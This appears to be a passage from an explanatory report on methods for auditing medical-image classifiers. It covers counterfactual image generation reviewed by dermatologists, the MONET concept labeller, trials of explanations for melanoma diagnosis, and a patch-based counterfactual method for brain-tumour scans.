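A dermatologist judged the skin explanations plausible, and the X-ray result matched what a cardiologist would expect. Plausibility is weak evidence here, because doctors already know that unfamiliar skin types and views cause errors. A more informative test would mix the explanations with ones from other images and ask the doctors to pick out the right ones.

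### Letting dermatologists name the changes

DeGrave and colleagues first generated images that changed a classifier's prediction, then asked dermatologists what was different about them. They posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the journal version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

The audit covered five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two of these, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. ModelDerm and DeepDerm come from academic research, and the fifth is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The audit used ordinary photographs and *dermoscopic* images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

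For each classifier and image type, the researchers trained a generator that turns one image into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The training didn't reward changes that don't affect the prediction. Two dermatologists first removed images with visible artefacts. They then compared the remaining pairs independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists used for the other pairs and could add to.

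| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | The most frequent difference for every classifier, nearly always towards "malignant" |
| Darker surrounding skin | The second most frequent in ordinary photographs, towards "malignant" |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards "benign" for DeepDerm, towards "malignant" for Scanoma |
| More hair | Usually towards "benign" in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards "malignant" in photographs |
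| More visible skin grooves | Towards "benign" for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Like dermatologists, the classifiers treat a darker lesion as a warning sign. Their response to the colour of the surrounding skin is more worrying. The generator can change lighting and skin tone together, so the researchers could not tell which of them the classifiers respond to. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a separate set of 282 photographs with diverse skin tones.

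This approach can find attributes that nobody would have listed beforehand, such as skin grooves. It still misses differences that dermatologists don't notice or can't describe. The images in a pair also often differ in several ways, so a frequently noted attribute might not change the label by itself.

Colour was the only attribute the researchers could edit separately. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images again moved DeepDerm towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant". The largest change in output for any colour was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the label of a borderline case. This confirms the finding for colour, but the researchers did not check hair, grooves and brown spots in this way.

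The attribute frequencies are averages over the two dermatologists, so they don't show how well the two agreed. A difference that one dermatologist noted in every pair and the other never noted would have the same frequency as one that both noted in half the pairs. The researchers also asked the dermatologists which version looked more like melanoma and compared their answers with the classifiers' predictions. Scanoma's predictions agreed most with the dermatologists' answers, although other classifiers were more accurate. So a classifier can respond to much the same things as a dermatologist and still make more mistakes than other classifiers.

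Most of the study is about what moves the predictions in general. For actual errors, the paper gives three examples:

- Scanoma called a benign lesion malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists among the researchers would have taken a sample of it too.
- ModelDerm missed a melanoma. To call it malignant, it needed a *lighter* lesion, more redness and less hair, and dermatologists would not associate lighter pigment with cancer.
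- Scanoma called another benign lesion malignant, partly because the skin around it had few visible grooves.

These cases suggest different fixes. In the first, the classifier made a mistake that a good doctor might also make, so better images or a biopsy may be the only remedy. The other two point to faults in the classifier. To find how many errors each fault causes, an auditor would have to compare the frequencies for wrong and right predictions.

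### Labelling medical concepts automatically

A dermatologist can get through only a few hundred pairs in a day. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues therefore built MONET, a model that labels attributes in skin images (*Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, 2023). They trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with descriptions from the medical literature. MONET scores how well each image represents a concept (University of Washington, *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, 2024). An auditor could score a whole test set for "hair" or "ulcer" and compare the classifier's error rates on images with high and low scores.

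The preprint reports that dermatologists verified MONET's labels and that MONET outperformed models trained on images with expert concept labels. A later description, AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, calls it only competitive with such models. Either result would be impressive for a labeller that needs no concept annotations. But as with CLIP's labels for faces, accuracy can vary widely between concepts, so someone still has to check a sample for every concept in the results.

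MONET was trained on articles and textbooks, and *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* describes a lack of diverse skin tones in textbooks, dermatology research and the training data of classifiers. MONET may therefore be least reliable for the same patients as the classifier under audit. If it often misses redness on dark skin, for instance, an audit would understate how many errors involve redness. An auditor should check MONET's labels separately for light and dark skin.

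### Whether clinicians make better decisions

A medical concept bottleneck model, such as Koh and colleagues' arthritis model, lets a doctor see and correct the signs it predicts. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a study of skin lesions, describes growing interest in such models but calls the need for detailed annotations a major obstacle. DeGrave wrote in 2024 that he had not observed any such models in clinical use. MONET, too, is mainly a research tool, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*.

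Some evidence suggests that explanations in medical terms help doctors. In the 2025 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on melanomas and on moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that gave explanations than with one that gave only predictions. If the images were evenly split, that is about one more correct diagnosis per 36 images. The gain was statistically significant, but 16 images cover few kinds of lesion and few mistakes by the system.

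The explanations could also produce an average gain either by helping doctors reject wrong advice or just by persuading them to accept right advice more often. Only the first would show that doctors can use the explanations to find the system's errors. The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found more fixations when the dermatologists disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement takes effort.

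*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. More trust helps patients when the system is right but can harm them when it is wrong. A trial of whether explanations help doctors find errors should therefore include enough wrong predictions to compare how often doctors overrule them with and without explanations. It should also measure how often doctors overrule correct predictions, because a doctor who rejected every prediction would catch every error.

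### A changed patch instead of a named concept

An auditor can also examine an error without naming a concept or attribute. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a classifier missed a tumour, and the small change to the pixels that would have made it label the scan "tumour".

Their method needs no image generator. It works as follows:

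1. For scans that the classifier labelled "tumour", a program covers parts of each image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label.
2. For the missed case, the method picks the most similar of these scans and takes the brightness values from its set of pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the missed scan and moves the pixels inside it step by step towards those values.
4. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

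The researchers tested this on 560 brain images that a classifier had labelled tumour-free. The better version of the method changed 85% of the labels while keeping the images fairly similar to the originals (within 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where identical images score 0). A generator trained for the same purpose also changed most labels, but altered the images much more and made them look alike, as if it had learned one standard change. Kelly and colleagues criticise such generators because a change may reflect the generator rather than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining some of their generators and checking that the same attributes changed.

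The altered patch shows that this change is enough to alter this classifier's answer, but not why the classifier missed the tumour. In the experiments, the rectangle's position came from the other patient's scan, so the rectangle may not cover the missed tumour. All the patients had brain tumours, but the 560 images included slices with no visible tumour, and the method can change the classifier's answer for these to "tumour" in the same way. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the classifier's answers are easy to change.

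The method lets a clinician choose where to place the rectangle. If she places it on a missed tumour and a slight brightening changes the label, low contrast is a plausible cause of the miss. To find out whether it explains other misses, she would have to use a named attribute again, measuring the contrast of many tumours and comparing the ones the classifier found with the ones it missed. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the altered images useful.
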